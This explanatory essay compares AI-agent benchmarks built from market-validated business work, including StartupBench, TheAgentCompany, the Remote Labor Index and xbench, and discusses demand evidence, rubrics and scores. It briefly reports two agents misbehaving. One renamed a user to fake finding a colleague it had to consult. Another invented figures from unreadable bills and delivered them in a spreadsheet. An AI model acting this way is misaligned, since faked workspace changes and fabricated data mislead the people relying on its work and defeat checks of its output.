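# Benchmarking AI agents on complete business workflows with proven market demand

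## What it means to test an agent on work with proven demand

An AI agent is a language model running in software that lets it take many steps with tools such as a web browser, files and program code. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can open a spreadsheet, look up and enter a missing figure, and find and fix a broken formula before reporting back. Companies have begun to give agents work that employees or contractors used to do, and a company considering this wants to know beforehand how much of the work an agent will finish. The usual way to find out is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, so that different agents face the same test.

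Most tasks in existing agent benchmarks are synthetic, meaning that a person or a model wrote them for the test without evidence that anyone wants them done. A newer group of benchmarks uses market-validated tasks, which come from work that people outside the research team already use or pay for. A high score on market-validated tasks should mean more than a high score on synthetic ones. How much more depends on what the evidence of demand supports, which varies a good deal between benchmarks.

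### A Monday-morning job

At a thirty-person firm that sells booking software to dental clinics, the sales manager might want a list of twenty potential buyers every Monday. To do this lead research, as salespeople call it, someone has to search the web for clinics in the right region that still take bookings by telephone, find out who manages each one, check every name against the firm's customer database to avoid pitching to existing clients, and put the results in a spreadsheet with a link supporting each claim.

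The deliverable is the file, message or changed record that the agent must hand over, which in this job is the spreadsheet. A test of this job is end-to-end if the agent receives the manager's request and must produce the finished spreadsheet without a human doing any of the steps. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of agent design and evaluation, gives the end-to-end question as "did the workflow complete correctly" rather than whether the text sounded plausible. Testing the steps one at a time makes the agent look better at the whole job than it is. If the job has ten steps and the agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole job right only about 60% of the time.

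A benchmark can grade the spreadsheet with a rubric, a list of requirements that are checked separately, such as twenty rows, every listed clinic in the region, every contact still in the job, and no existing customers. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model (an LLM judge). Suppose the rubric has ten requirements, success means meeting all ten, and the agent meets nine every Monday for ten weeks. Its partial credit, the share of requirements met, is 90%, while its completion rate, the share of tasks on which it meets the full standard, is zero. Both figures are correct, but if the agent keeps missing the check against the customer database, the manager cannot safely use any of the lists until somebody redoes that check.

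A software company could build an agent that only does lead research, but a general-purpose agent must handle different kinds of work, such as lead research and contract review, with the same set-up. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies this condition strictly, testing each version of its agent unchanged in every environment. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) observe in *TheMCPCompany* that general-purpose agents mostly work through a browser, a command line and a code interpreter, because the services they need differ from task to task.

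### The six parts of delegated work

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, breaks delegated work into six parts, all of which are present in the Monday job. The task is the manager's request and its limits: twenty clinics, the region, the permissions, and what counts as done. The model makes the decisions. The harness, which some writers call the scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions the model proposes, and sets limits. The workspace is where the work happens, here the web, the shared drive and the customer database, and its contents change as the work goes on. The outcome is what the agent produces, which may be an answer, a file, a changed record, or several of these that have to agree with one another. Verification checks the outcome against the task.

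In the survey's notation, the agent consists of a model M and a harness H. It starts from a task T and a workspace in its initial state E₀. When it stops, it leaves behind a record of its actions τ, a workspace in a new state E, and an outcome O. The assessment S is then

S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

where V stands for verification. This is only bookkeeping, but it keeps two facts in view. One is that the score belongs to the model and the harness jointly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the AI company, makes the same point, and separates the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, the software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades. The other is that verification can look past the agent's closing message. A flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight; Anthropic counts as the outcome whether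 a reservation exists in the database.

None of the six parts requires that anyone want the work done, so a team could specify a task precisely, build a workspace for it and verify the outcome without error even if the task is of no use to anybody.

### Why invented tasks came under suspicion

*StartupBench*, a benchmark of August 2026, takes its tasks from AI products with demonstrated adoption because progress on tasks that researchers selected may not extend to the work that users want from AI. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, had already criticised some earlier teams for going through their own action histories and picking tasks that resembled their daily work. This method favoured whatever matters to academic computer scientists and took no account of how important or time-consuming a task was.

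Ease of grading also distorts the selection. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, but not whether a manager has handled a dispute between two departments sensibly. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks onto the US government's catalogue of occupations. They found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate, so agents could in principle attempt much of it, yet it accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounted for 0.3%. They attributed this pattern to "methodological convenience".

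A language model did the mapping, though two human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 examples. A larger problem is that employment is a poor proxy for demand for agents. Many people work in management, but that does not mean many of them want an agent to manage for them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues also acknowledge that programming skill can speed up work in other fields. Still, the gap between 88% and 1.4% is too large for these reservations to account for.

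*DelegateEval* (2026), a benchmark for platforms on which agents provide services, describes a rule for delegating work to AI: if nobody can reliably verify the result of a subtask, split it further until somebody can. The rule is prudent for a company handing out work, but a benchmark designer who follows it ends up testing small, checkable fragments instead of the whole job.

### TheAgentCompany

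TheAgentCompany is a useful case because its makers saw the problem clearly but solved only part of it. They built an imaginary software start-up with working internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. The agent could message colleagues, played by a language model, to get information missing from the request. The 175 tasks covered software engineering, project management, finance, human resources and administration. Twenty people, including computer science students, software engineers and project managers, spent about 3,000 hours making them.

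To choose the setting, Xu, Song and colleagues multiplied the number of people in each US job category by the median salary, which gives a rough value for all the work done in it. General managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers ranked high. They dropped nursing and other physical work and chose a software company, where the remaining kinds of job are found together. They chose the individual tasks without such economic evidence, by consulting the government's task lists, drawing on the experience of co-authors, and brainstorming with language models. They acknowledge that this may have left "some disconnect" with what people in companies actually do.

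Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and in most cases a short program decides whether the agent has passed them. Full completion means passing every checkpoint. The partial score is

½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

so an agent that earns eight points out of ten scores 0.4, and one that earns all ten scores 1. In the paper's 2025 revision the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Working backwards through the formula, it earned about 48% of the available points on an average task, and only about a quarter of them on an average task that it failed. Most of its failures, then, were probably not near misses.

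The harness also affected the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in one harness and 4.0% in another. The best result rose from 24.0% on an older version of the main harness to 30.3% on the newer one, but the models tested were also newer, so the rise cannot be credited to either change alone.

Agents did better on software engineering than on administration and finance, though most people would find the administrative and financial tasks easier. Xu, Song and colleagues suspect that developers had been training for the coding benchmarks, and that models have little administrative material to learn from because companies keep those records private. If they are right, a skewed choice of test tasks had already shaped what the models were good at. One agent could not find the person it was supposed to consult, so it renamed another user to match, which shows why graders need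 to inspect the workspace.

The paper also notes that its tasks are fairly simple, because programs had to grade them, and that it has no human results for comparison. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made a small comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They hired 48 freelancers for 16 tasks, some of them from TheAgentCompany, and ran four agent set-ups on the same work. The agents were far faster, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered them in a spreadsheet. All these scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what an agent can do at the end of 2026.

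Others have extended the simulated firm or filled its gaps. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave agents more than 18,000 specialised tools in place of the browser and added tasks on Microsoft's cloud platform. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) added finance tasks, which TheAgentCompany had covered only briefly. Simulated offices are still in use. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), with 555 tasks in customer-management software, runs entirely on made-up records so that testers can reset them after every run and need no access to a live system. Tasks that use made-up records can still have proven demand. For example, a team could copy the Monday job from a real sales department and fill the database with fictitious clinics.

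### Four kinds of market evidence

Xu, Du and colleagues group benchmarks by how their makers built the tasks. This puts TheAgentCompany and StartupBench in the same group, which covers tasks from professional activities and workspaces. The two belong in different groups if benchmarks are sorted by evidence of demand.

One sign of demand for work is that people already use a product that does it. StartupBench relies on this sort of evidence. For example, a start-up might sell an AI lead finder that several thousand sales teams log in to every week. Unlike evidence from human labour, this shows that users wanted a machine to do the job. It is weaker evidence of quality, because people put up with tools whose output they have to fix, and the product may cover only part of the job.

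A client's payment for a particular job is evidence of demand. For example, a firm might have hired a freelancer to research twenty clinics for a fixed fee, and would then have a brief, a price and a finished spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index uses paid remote projects of this kind. The strength of this evidence is that it concerns a specific piece of work, but the client was paying a human professional and may not want the same thing from an agent.

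Another sign of demand is that an employer pays wages to someone whose job includes the task. GDPval, which uses tasks written by experts in various occupations, relies on this kind of evidence. A wage covers a whole week of work and doesn't show what each task is worth, so somebody has to judge which tasks matter. TheAgentCompany used wage evidence in its loosest form, to pick occupations.

Finally, a customer may buy what the agent itself produces, as in the few trials that have let agents manage real money. This evidence of demand comes after the agent has done the work, and the buyer is risking money. But sales also depend on price, advertising and luck, so a month of poor sales is not enough to tell which factor was responsible.

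*JobBench* (2026), which builds on surveys of workers, objects that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index tell "a replacement story" because they choose work by its economic value. The objection is partly fair, since the work an employer will pay for differs from the work an employee would gladly hand over. Xu, Du and colleagues also warn that what a human earned for a task is not what a company gains by giving it to an agent, because someone still has to explain the job, check the result and fix the failures.

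### A validated task and a validated grade

Market evidence can support the choice of task, the standard of grading, or both, and these claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a benchmark includes the Monday job because thousands of teams use a product that does it. Their use is a reason to think the job is worth testing, but not a reason to trust the rubric. If the research team wrote the ten requirements on its own, an agent with 90% partial credit has met 90% of what the team supposed a sales manager would want. Conversely, a team would have market evidence for the grading but not for the task if it invented a job and then asked twenty sales managers to accept or reject the results at their own expense.

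Product use alone therefore shows only that there is demand for the task. A paid freelance job shows this too, and it can also help with grading because the professional's finished work sets a standard that a client once paid for. However, the people who compare the agent's version with that work are usually standing in for the client. When wages are the evidence of demand, experts from the occupation can grade the work, but they are giving an informed opinion about what an employer would accept. Only a live sale provides direct evidence of both demand for the task and acceptance of the agent's work, and even then the buyer can judge only what is visible that day. For example, a sales manager who buys a list of twenty contacts on Monday may learn on Thursday that four of them have changed jobs.

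## Selecting tasks from products that people already use

To win customers, a start-up that sells an AI product has to find a job that people want done, work out the steps, and decide what the customer should receive. *StartupBench* tests general-purpose agents on jobs that start-ups have already worked out in this way.

### From a product to a task

StartupBench draws its tasks from AI products with demonstrated adoption. The team studied how each product worked and who used it, then identified workflows in a range of professional fields where there was already practical demand for AI. They turned each workflow into a complete task ending in a deliverable and wrote a detailed rubric for it. They ran a selection of models in the same harness, so that a difference in score would reflect the model and not the software around it.

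Several thousand sales teams log in to the imaginary lead finder every week. A researcher would trace how they use it. The user describes the buyers they want, and the product searches the web, removes existing customers and exports a list. The researcher would also find out who the users are, since a sales manager and a recruiter might want different things from the same search. The task then becomes a written request for twenty dental clinics, with the customer records attached. The agent has to return the spreadsheet that a customer would get from the lead finder, without using the lead finder itself.

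Popular products can also supply a very different kind of test. Mercor (2026), an AI data company, chose twelve widely used business applications for its SWE-Marathon-Ext benchmark, in areas such as scheduling, customer records and human resources, and had models build a copy of each from scratch. Success shows that a model can write complicated software, but not that it can find twenty clinics, which is the work the software's customers care about.

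Xu, Du and colleagues report that StartupBench weights the requirements in a rubric by importance and counts a task as completed if the agent's weighted score is at least 90 out of 100. Completed work can therefore include a small flaw. Suppose (the weights here are invented) that the clinic list has eight minor requirements worth one point each and two major ones worth three points each: no existing customers, and every contact still in the job. An agent that breaks one minor requirement earns 13 of the 14 points, or 93%, and completes the task. An agent that includes an existing customer earns 11, or 79%, and fails.

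The grader is also an agent, and it opens a separate session for each requirement. StartupBench found that grading this way agreed with domain experts more often than a single overall judgement did.

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare their benchmark with thirteen others and class a StartupBench task as one long workflow. StartupBench's published protocol does not provide for new information arriving partway through, feedback from the client, or grading at intermediate stages, and no task builds on what the agent delivered in an earlier one. The agent therefore does the whole job in one go, and the sales manager cannot look at a draft and say that orthodontists don't count. People who use AI products routinely make such corrections, and this difference matters for what their use is evidence of.

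### A completion rate of about 30%

The strongest model completed about 30% of the tasks. Models made substantial partial progress on many of the others, but work that scores 85 still counts as a failure under the 90-point rule.

The precision of the 30% figure depends on the number of tasks, which StartupBench's abstract does not give. With 50 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way; with 300, it would be about 5. The margin matters little for the broad conclusion, because a success rate of 17% or 43% would still be far from reliable, but it matters a great deal for a claim that one model beat another by four points.

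The StartupBench team traced many of the failures to complex instructions and a lack of domain expertise. With the clinic list, an agent given complex instructions might search well but, by the fifteenth clinic, stop applying the manager's requirement to include only those still taking bookings by telephone. An agent without domain expertise might list four branches of a dental chain as four buyers, even though chains buy their software centrally.

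These causes can be hard to tell apart. For example, nobody told the agent about dental chains. An expert who writes the rubric may think this too obvious to mention, and then the agent's failure looks like ignorance of the trade, even though one more sentence in the request would have prevented it. The distinction matters because a company can deal with forgotten instructions by having the harness check each one before the agent finishes, but it has to supply missing expertise through documents or training.

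Choosing tasks from successful products may also select for tasks on which general-purpose agents are weak, especially in expertise. A start-up can charge for a specialised product only if customers think it does something that a general assistant doesn't, and applying knowledge of a trade is an obvious example. If a general chatbot could produce good clinic lists from a one-line request, fewer sales teams would pay for a lead finder. If the benchmark does select for such tasks, 30% understates what general-purpose models could do across all the work that people want from AI. The effect is probably not huge, since people also buy specialised products because they are convenient or connect to software they already have.

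The figure is from August 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Scores on other benchmarks vary widely. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of 77 everyday personal and workplace requests that depend on current information from the web, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tied for first place in November with 54.55%, or 42 tasks. The rate across all 23 agent set-ups was 32.30%. In DeliverBench, Claude Opus 5 passed half of 150 subtasks taken from professional projects, again with a threshold of 90 points, and no other system passed more than 36%. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build web applications from scratch, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 93.77%.

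None of these numbers can be converted into a StartupBench score. The shared 90-point threshold doesn't help much, because 90 points on a lenient rubric may be easier to get than 70 on a severe one. The range does suggest that models have progressed much further with software than with mixed professional work. A current model would probably complete more than 30% of StartupBench, but it would be rash to assume a score close to the one for web applications.

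### What counts as adoption

"Demonstrated adoption" could mean several things, and StartupBench's abstract sets no threshold for it. Designers repeating the selection would have to choose among several kinds of evidence, and that choice can lead them to quite different products.

The number of users is usually the easiest figure to find. A large number shows that many people thought the product worth trying, but not that it helped them, since people sign up out of curiosity, for a free trial, or because their employer bought an account for everybody. It also doesn't show which features they used. If a lead finder also writes sales emails, most of its users may have come for the emails.

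Retention, the share of users who remain after some period, is better evidence than sign-ups because disappointed people have had time to leave. Suppose 10,000 people sign up for the lead finder in January and 800 still use it in July, while 1,500 sign up for a contract checker and 900 stay. A designer would pick the lead finder based on sign-ups but the contract checker based on retention. I think the second choice is right only if the two jobs come up equally often. Retention can mislead when they don't, since a product that prepares annual accounts may look abandoned for eleven months of the year. Retention can also overstate a product's appeal, as when a customer has signed a two-year contract or has put so much data into the product that leaving is a nuisance.

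Revenue shows that customers thought a product was worth paying for and weren't just curious about it, but start-ups have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. They often quote annual recurring revenue, which is usually a recent month's subscription income multiplied by twelve. If a start-up counts a one-off $50,000 trial contract in that month's income, it adds $600,000 to the annual figure. Startupage, a website that ranks start-ups, provides an outside check by taking revenue data directly from payment providers such as Stripe, but it can rank only the companies that agree to connect their accounts.

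Exaggerated revenue is less of a problem for choosing tasks, though, than for investing. A start-up that claims three times its real revenue still has paying customers, and the job they pay for is still a candidate for the benchmark. The problem is serious if the designer uses revenue to decide how many tasks to take from each product, or if the customers are mostly companies trying the product once. A more basic limitation is that even an accurate revenue figure covers the whole product, so the designer cannot tell from it whether customers are paying for the list, the emails or the connection to their customer database.

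Funding is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because it reflects what investors expect customers to want, and investors are usually wrong about any given company. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky et al., 2025), a benchmark for predicting which founders will succeed, puts the market-wide success rate at 1.9%. The start-up programme Y Combinator did 1.7 times as well (about 3.2%), and the top investment firms did 2.9 times as well (about 5.5%). Investors can make money at such rates because one great success pays for many failures, but for a benchmark designer, every task drawn from a product that nobody wanted is wasted. However, a company can also fail for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a stronger competitor selling the same thing.

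The best evidence of demand would be data on paying customers' repeated use of each feature. Start-ups seldom have a reason to publish this data, so researchers will normally have to combine weaker figures.

### Records of what people ask for

A designer could also skip the products and look at what people ask a general-purpose AI to do. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organisations buy for their staff. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors, so they could use data that outsiders lack.

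They found that the amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Text generated for organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025 grew roughly fourfold. If the June total is 1, these existing customers went from 1 to about 4, and newer customers added the other 3. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers using the product more, which is a better sign of demand than new contracts alone. However, because the measure counts text, a model that gives longer answers will raise it even if nobody has asked for more.

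Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues used software to sort 8.7 million messages from staff at 973 organisations by type of task. Writing, communication and pulling information together were the most common tasks, but people also used the product for research, planning, data analysis, legal work and finance. A list like this has an advantage over a list of start-ups because it includes work that people use AI for even when no company has built a product for it.

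A message is seldom a whole job. An employee who asks for a clearer version of a paragraph may have spent the morning working on the report it belongs to. A benchmark built from the most frequent requests would therefore test fragments of work, such as rewriting a paragraph. To test whole workflows, its designers would have to find out what the employee was trying to produce, as StartupBench did by studying products and their users.

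The records also overrepresent some companies and workers. Among American public companies, those that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that had not, and within organisations early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. The task data exclude organisations that were no longer active six months after adopting, as well as anything employees did through personal accounts.

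*ShellBench* (2026) partly avoids the fragment problem by basing each task on a real user request. But the requests come from people's personal lives, and a request to plan a holiday, for example, is weak evidence of what a business would delegate.

### xbench and technology-market fit

*xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) started from what people in a profession do in a working day. It came out of HongShan, a Chinese venture capital firm, and reflects an investor's interest in which agent products will sell. Its makers treat an agent's value in a field as three quantities multiplied together: how well the technology works, what a single task is worth, and how many such tasks people want done. A benchmark can measure only the first of these, so they used market size to choose which fields to test. They preferred fields where agents were moderately good, because they reasoned that a field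 where agents already do well is crowded with competitors and one where they do badly has nothing to sell.

They began with recruitment and marketing. For recruitment, they asked headhunters how they divided their week and how important each activity was, then sorted the activities by whether an AI could do them and whether anyone could grade the result. Searching for candidates met both criteria, while interviewing them met neither. They thought an AI could phone strangers for information, but they had no way to grade it. The final 50 recruitment tasks come from headhunters' business. In some, the agent reads a job description and names the companies where suitable people are likely to work. In others, it fills in a person's career history or identifies somebody from a set of clues. The 50 marketing tasks use real requests from advertisers, and the agent has to match each request with suitable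 online influencers from a pool of 836.

xbench proposes assessing what it calls technology-market fit by plotting agents' scores against cost and drawing two curves. One shows the lowest score that buyers will accept at each price, and the other shows the highest score that current technology can achieve at that cost. The fit begins where the curves cross. Suppose a headhunter would pay nothing for a list of candidates if half are unsuitable, but would pay $20 if nine in ten are suitable. An agent that can produce the better list for $5 has a market, while one that needs $50 of computing does not, even though both would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

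If it worked, this would connect a score to a buying decision much more directly than StartupBench does, but it depends on knowing the market's curve, which is the hard part. Chen, Ren and colleagues put the global recruitment market at about $700 billion, and the part that companies hand to outside recruiters at $11.9 billion in 2024, rising to a projected $37 billion by 2031. These figures can't replace the curve, because they measure spending on recruitment by people. They show that the work is valuable, but a company that pays a headhunter may be paying mostly for the phone calls and the salary negotiation, which xbench leaves out because nobody can yet test them automatically. However, Chen, Ren and colleagues also say that collecting information typically takes up more than half of a recruiter's time.

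Demand also changes. An influencer who was a good match for an advertiser in spring may have stopped posting by autumn. The xbench team therefore marks each task as static or dynamic and plans to keep collecting new ones from live business. Another benchmark, Claw-Eval-Live, refreshes its tasks based on public signs of which workflows people want. Fresh tasks keep a benchmark close to current demand and make it harder for developers to train on the answers. However, they also make scores harder to compare, since a rise from 40% to 50% between two editions may mean that agents improved or that the new tasks were easier. Running a few older agents on each new edition would help to separate the two, at some expense. StartupBench's link to demand rests on products that people were using in 2026, and it will weaken as those products change or disappear.

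### Fashion and missing work

Start-ups tend to build whatever investors are excited about, so a benchmark based on their products could favor fashionable tasks. Requiring that products already have users only partly solves this. It excludes fashionable products that nobody uses, but a well-funded start-up can attract users by selling its product at a loss for two years, and its user numbers will then reflect the discount as well as the demand.

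Start-ups and workers may have different priorities for automation. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford-led team asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they wanted an AI agent to take over, and compared the answers with what Y Combinator companies were building. About 41% of the matches between companies and tasks involved tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate.

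This is a problem for anyone who treats a list of start-ups as a list of what people want, but it is less damaging to StartupBench than it first appears. The Stanford team counted companies whether or not they had many customers. Also, workers don't usually buy business software. An employee may want to keep a task because it is enjoyable, or because losing it might mean losing the job, but the employer may still be keen to automate it, and that demand is real. The study does show that "market-validated" means validated by buyers, and that a benchmark of work employees would gladly hand over would contain different tasks.

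A benchmark of existing products also misses every task that no product serves yet. Some of these tasks are missing because AI could not do them when the start-ups were choosing what to build. Others involve confidential records, or belong to trades too small to interest an investor. This biases the selection towards work that AI could already partly do, which is the opposite of the bias implied by the point about specialised expertise. The bias would be a serious fault in a benchmark that claimed to measure how much of the economy agents can handle, but StartupBench supports a narrower claim about work that people already use AI for. Designers who want the missing tasks can look for them in freelance jobs and occupations, where evidence of demand does not require an existing AI product.

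### Running the start-up's own product

The most serious difficulty is that customers may be buying a product to help a person do the work, rather than to do all of it. A sales manager who uses the lead finder every week might delete three bad entries, correct a name and add a missing clinic. Her continued use doesn't show that she would accept the list without checking it. If StartupBench's rubrics describe a list that needs no correction, they set a higher standard than she does.

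They may be right to ask for more, since a company that wants to delegate work to an agent needs to know whether somebody will have to redo it. But asking for more makes it unclear what the 30% means. General-purpose agents could be far behind the products people use, or those products could also score about 30%, with their customers finishing the work by hand.

A simple control would separate these possibilities by giving the start-up's own product the same tasks and grading its deliverables with the same rubrics. StartupBench's reported comparison is between models in a common harness, so it can't separate them. Suppose a general-purpose agent completes 30% of the lead-research tasks. If the lead finder completes 80%, the agent is much worse than what customers already have. If the lead finder also completes 30%, the agent may be a good replacement for it despite the low score.

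Another useful run would give an ordinary customer the product and, say, twenty minutes to correct the result. If the lead finder completes 30% of the tasks alone and 90% with its user, then customers have been paying for help with the work rather than for full automation, and a fair test of the general-purpose agent would also give a person twenty minutes to correct its results.

The control has practical problems. A product may accept requests only through its own forms, so somebody has to rewrite the task to fit them without improving it. Start-ups update their products often, so the researchers would have to record the date of every run. Many products also run on the same few models that the benchmark tests, and for those the comparison is between harnesses. The control is still possible, and the xbench team has said it will report results for both specialised and general-purpose agents.

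Basing a task on an existing product can also bias the benchmark in that product's favor. If researchers write the task by studying what the lead finder does, the rubric may reward incidental features of its output, such as a company-size column that no customer reads. Researchers can avoid this by having sales managers who have never used the product write the requirements based on what they need in their routine work.

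## Selecting tasks from paid jobs and occupations

No AI product exists for a lot of paid work, such as when a client hires a freelancer to animate an advertisement or redraw a floor plan. Occupations offer a wider range of tasks than freelance jobs do, but weaker evidence of demand for any particular task.

### Turning an old job into a test

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from past freelance projects. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable.

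In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and removed those that did not suit a standard test. They advertised in the remaining categories for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work, and bought 550 projects from 358 people at an average of $41 each. Each project came with the brief, the input files, the finished deliverable, and the freelancer's report of the job's price and the hours it took. The team then checked that an outsider could do the job from the brief and files alone, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and organized every brief under the same three headings. After discarding unsuitable projects, they had 240, including about thirty found elsewhere online and a handful they had commissioned.

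In one project from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a client wanted five short animations to advertise a new pair of earbuds. The agent receives the brief and five pictures, and must return the clips and the 3D models used to make them. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the project, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. That is about twice the RLI average of 28.9 hours. The average price is $633. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects are very large, with reported maximums of 450 hours and $22,500.

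The projects have a total value of $143,991, which includes some estimates. When a freelancer had no sale price to report, the team accepted an estimate of what redoing the work would cost, and 5% of the projects have no price at all. Brand and Burnham are somewhat reassured about the self-reported hours because the hours correlate closely with the prices, but a freelancer who remembered only the price and worked out the hours from it would produce the same correlation.

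### What the selection rules remove

Mazeika and colleagues excluded from RLI any work that requires a physical presence, a team, or conversation with the client. They also excluded work on the client's live systems and work whose quality only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Graders had to be able to open the deliverable in a web browser and judge it immediately, which ruled out desktop and mobile applications. RLI's largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Brand and Burnham attribute this heavy skew towards multimedia to the requirement that people can assess the output by looking or listening.

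The team also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes sense for tracking progress, since a task that every agent passes can't show which agent is better. But it makes the score underestimate how much freelance work AI can do. As a hypothetical example, if writing were a tenth of the market and agents could do 80% of it, an agent that could do 2.5% of everything else could do about 10% of the whole market. StartupBench's selection may have the opposite bias.

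Other gaps come from how the team bought the projects. Freelancers could sell only work they had the right to sell, which probably excluded much confidential business work. Brand and Burnham also wonder whether the low pay gave people enough reason to supply realistic tasks. A freelancer paid $41 for the files from a $600 job may not bother to reconstruct what the client said by phone.

The dental-software firm's Monday lead list would have been eligible for RLI, because Upwork has a lead generation category and the team did not exclude it. But none of the 23 categories in the final set is lead generation. An RLI score therefore gives a sales manager only weak evidence about how well an agent would do that job, even though RLI has better evidence than most benchmarks that people pay for the work it tests.

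### From 2.5% to 15.8%

RLI's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects where human graders judge the agent's deliverable to be at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, had the highest rate at 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on five each, GPT-5 on four and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. The successful projects included advertisements, logos, interactive charts and sound effects for a video game.

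Many deliverables fell far short of what the client had requested. One video, for example, lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Graders found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults.

By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 4.2%, or ten projects. This could easily have been luck, since six successes in 240 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much clearer gains in July, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Even with a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way on 240 projects, the last figure is far above any from 2025. Some of the rise comes from a better harness and larger budgets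 rather than better models.

Early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%, for example, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains the earlier figure: the US government restricted access to the model when the testers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing ones, its rate would have been 14.6%. Only 35 successes fit both percentages:

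35 ÷ 218 = 16.1% and 35 ÷ 240 = 14.6%

The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 successes in the full set of 240 projects. Most likely, the testers finished the remaining 22 projects and Fable 5 passed three of them. The count of 38 is inferred from the percentage, but it is plausible because three out of 22 is 14%, close to the rate on the first 218. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, also describes the missing projects as evenly spread across fields and levels of difficulty. The 15.8% figure is better to use because it appears to cover the whole benchmark.

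The result is also hard to interpret because work that looks good can still fail. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety did not consider it acceptable as finished work. Human graders are still needed because an LLM judge gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 more than double their true scores.

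When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long the professional had taken, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. RLI's average project length of 29 hours shows that clients bought substantial work, but it does not explain the low scores; the skew toward multimedia probably explains more. Developers have released stronger models since July, so 15.8% probably understates what agents can do at the end of 2026.

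### Counting jobs or counting dollars

An automation rate counts every task equally, whether it is a $50 logo or a $5,000 building design. SWE-Lancer (2025), a benchmark of freelance software engineering, instead weights each task by what the client paid, so a $1,000 repair adds twenty times as much to the score as a $50 one. As with RLI, these past payments are also the evidence of demand.

RLI's first results show how much the choice of measure matters. Mazeika and colleagues added up the prices of the projects that each agent completed:

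| Agent | Projects completed | Share of 240 projects | Value completed | Share of total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |

Manus's share of the total is half as large when measured in dollars instead of projects, because it succeeded mostly on low-priced projects. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned $322 less. Counting projects helps a company estimate how many of its jobs it could hand over to agents, while dollar values are more useful for estimating how much of its freelance spending could be affected.

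However, a single expensive job can distort a score weighted by price. RLI's most expensive project, at $22,500, accounts for nearly 16% of the total value. An agent that completed only this one of the 240 projects would have an automation rate of 0.4%, but its share of the dollars would be about as large as Fable 5's automation rate. A designer who weights by price should therefore also publish the number of projects completed, and preferably the weighted result without the few most expensive jobs.

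The price of a completed project also isn't the amount a buyer saves by using an agent. Mazeika and colleagues address this with a measure they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs ÷ sum of the human prices)

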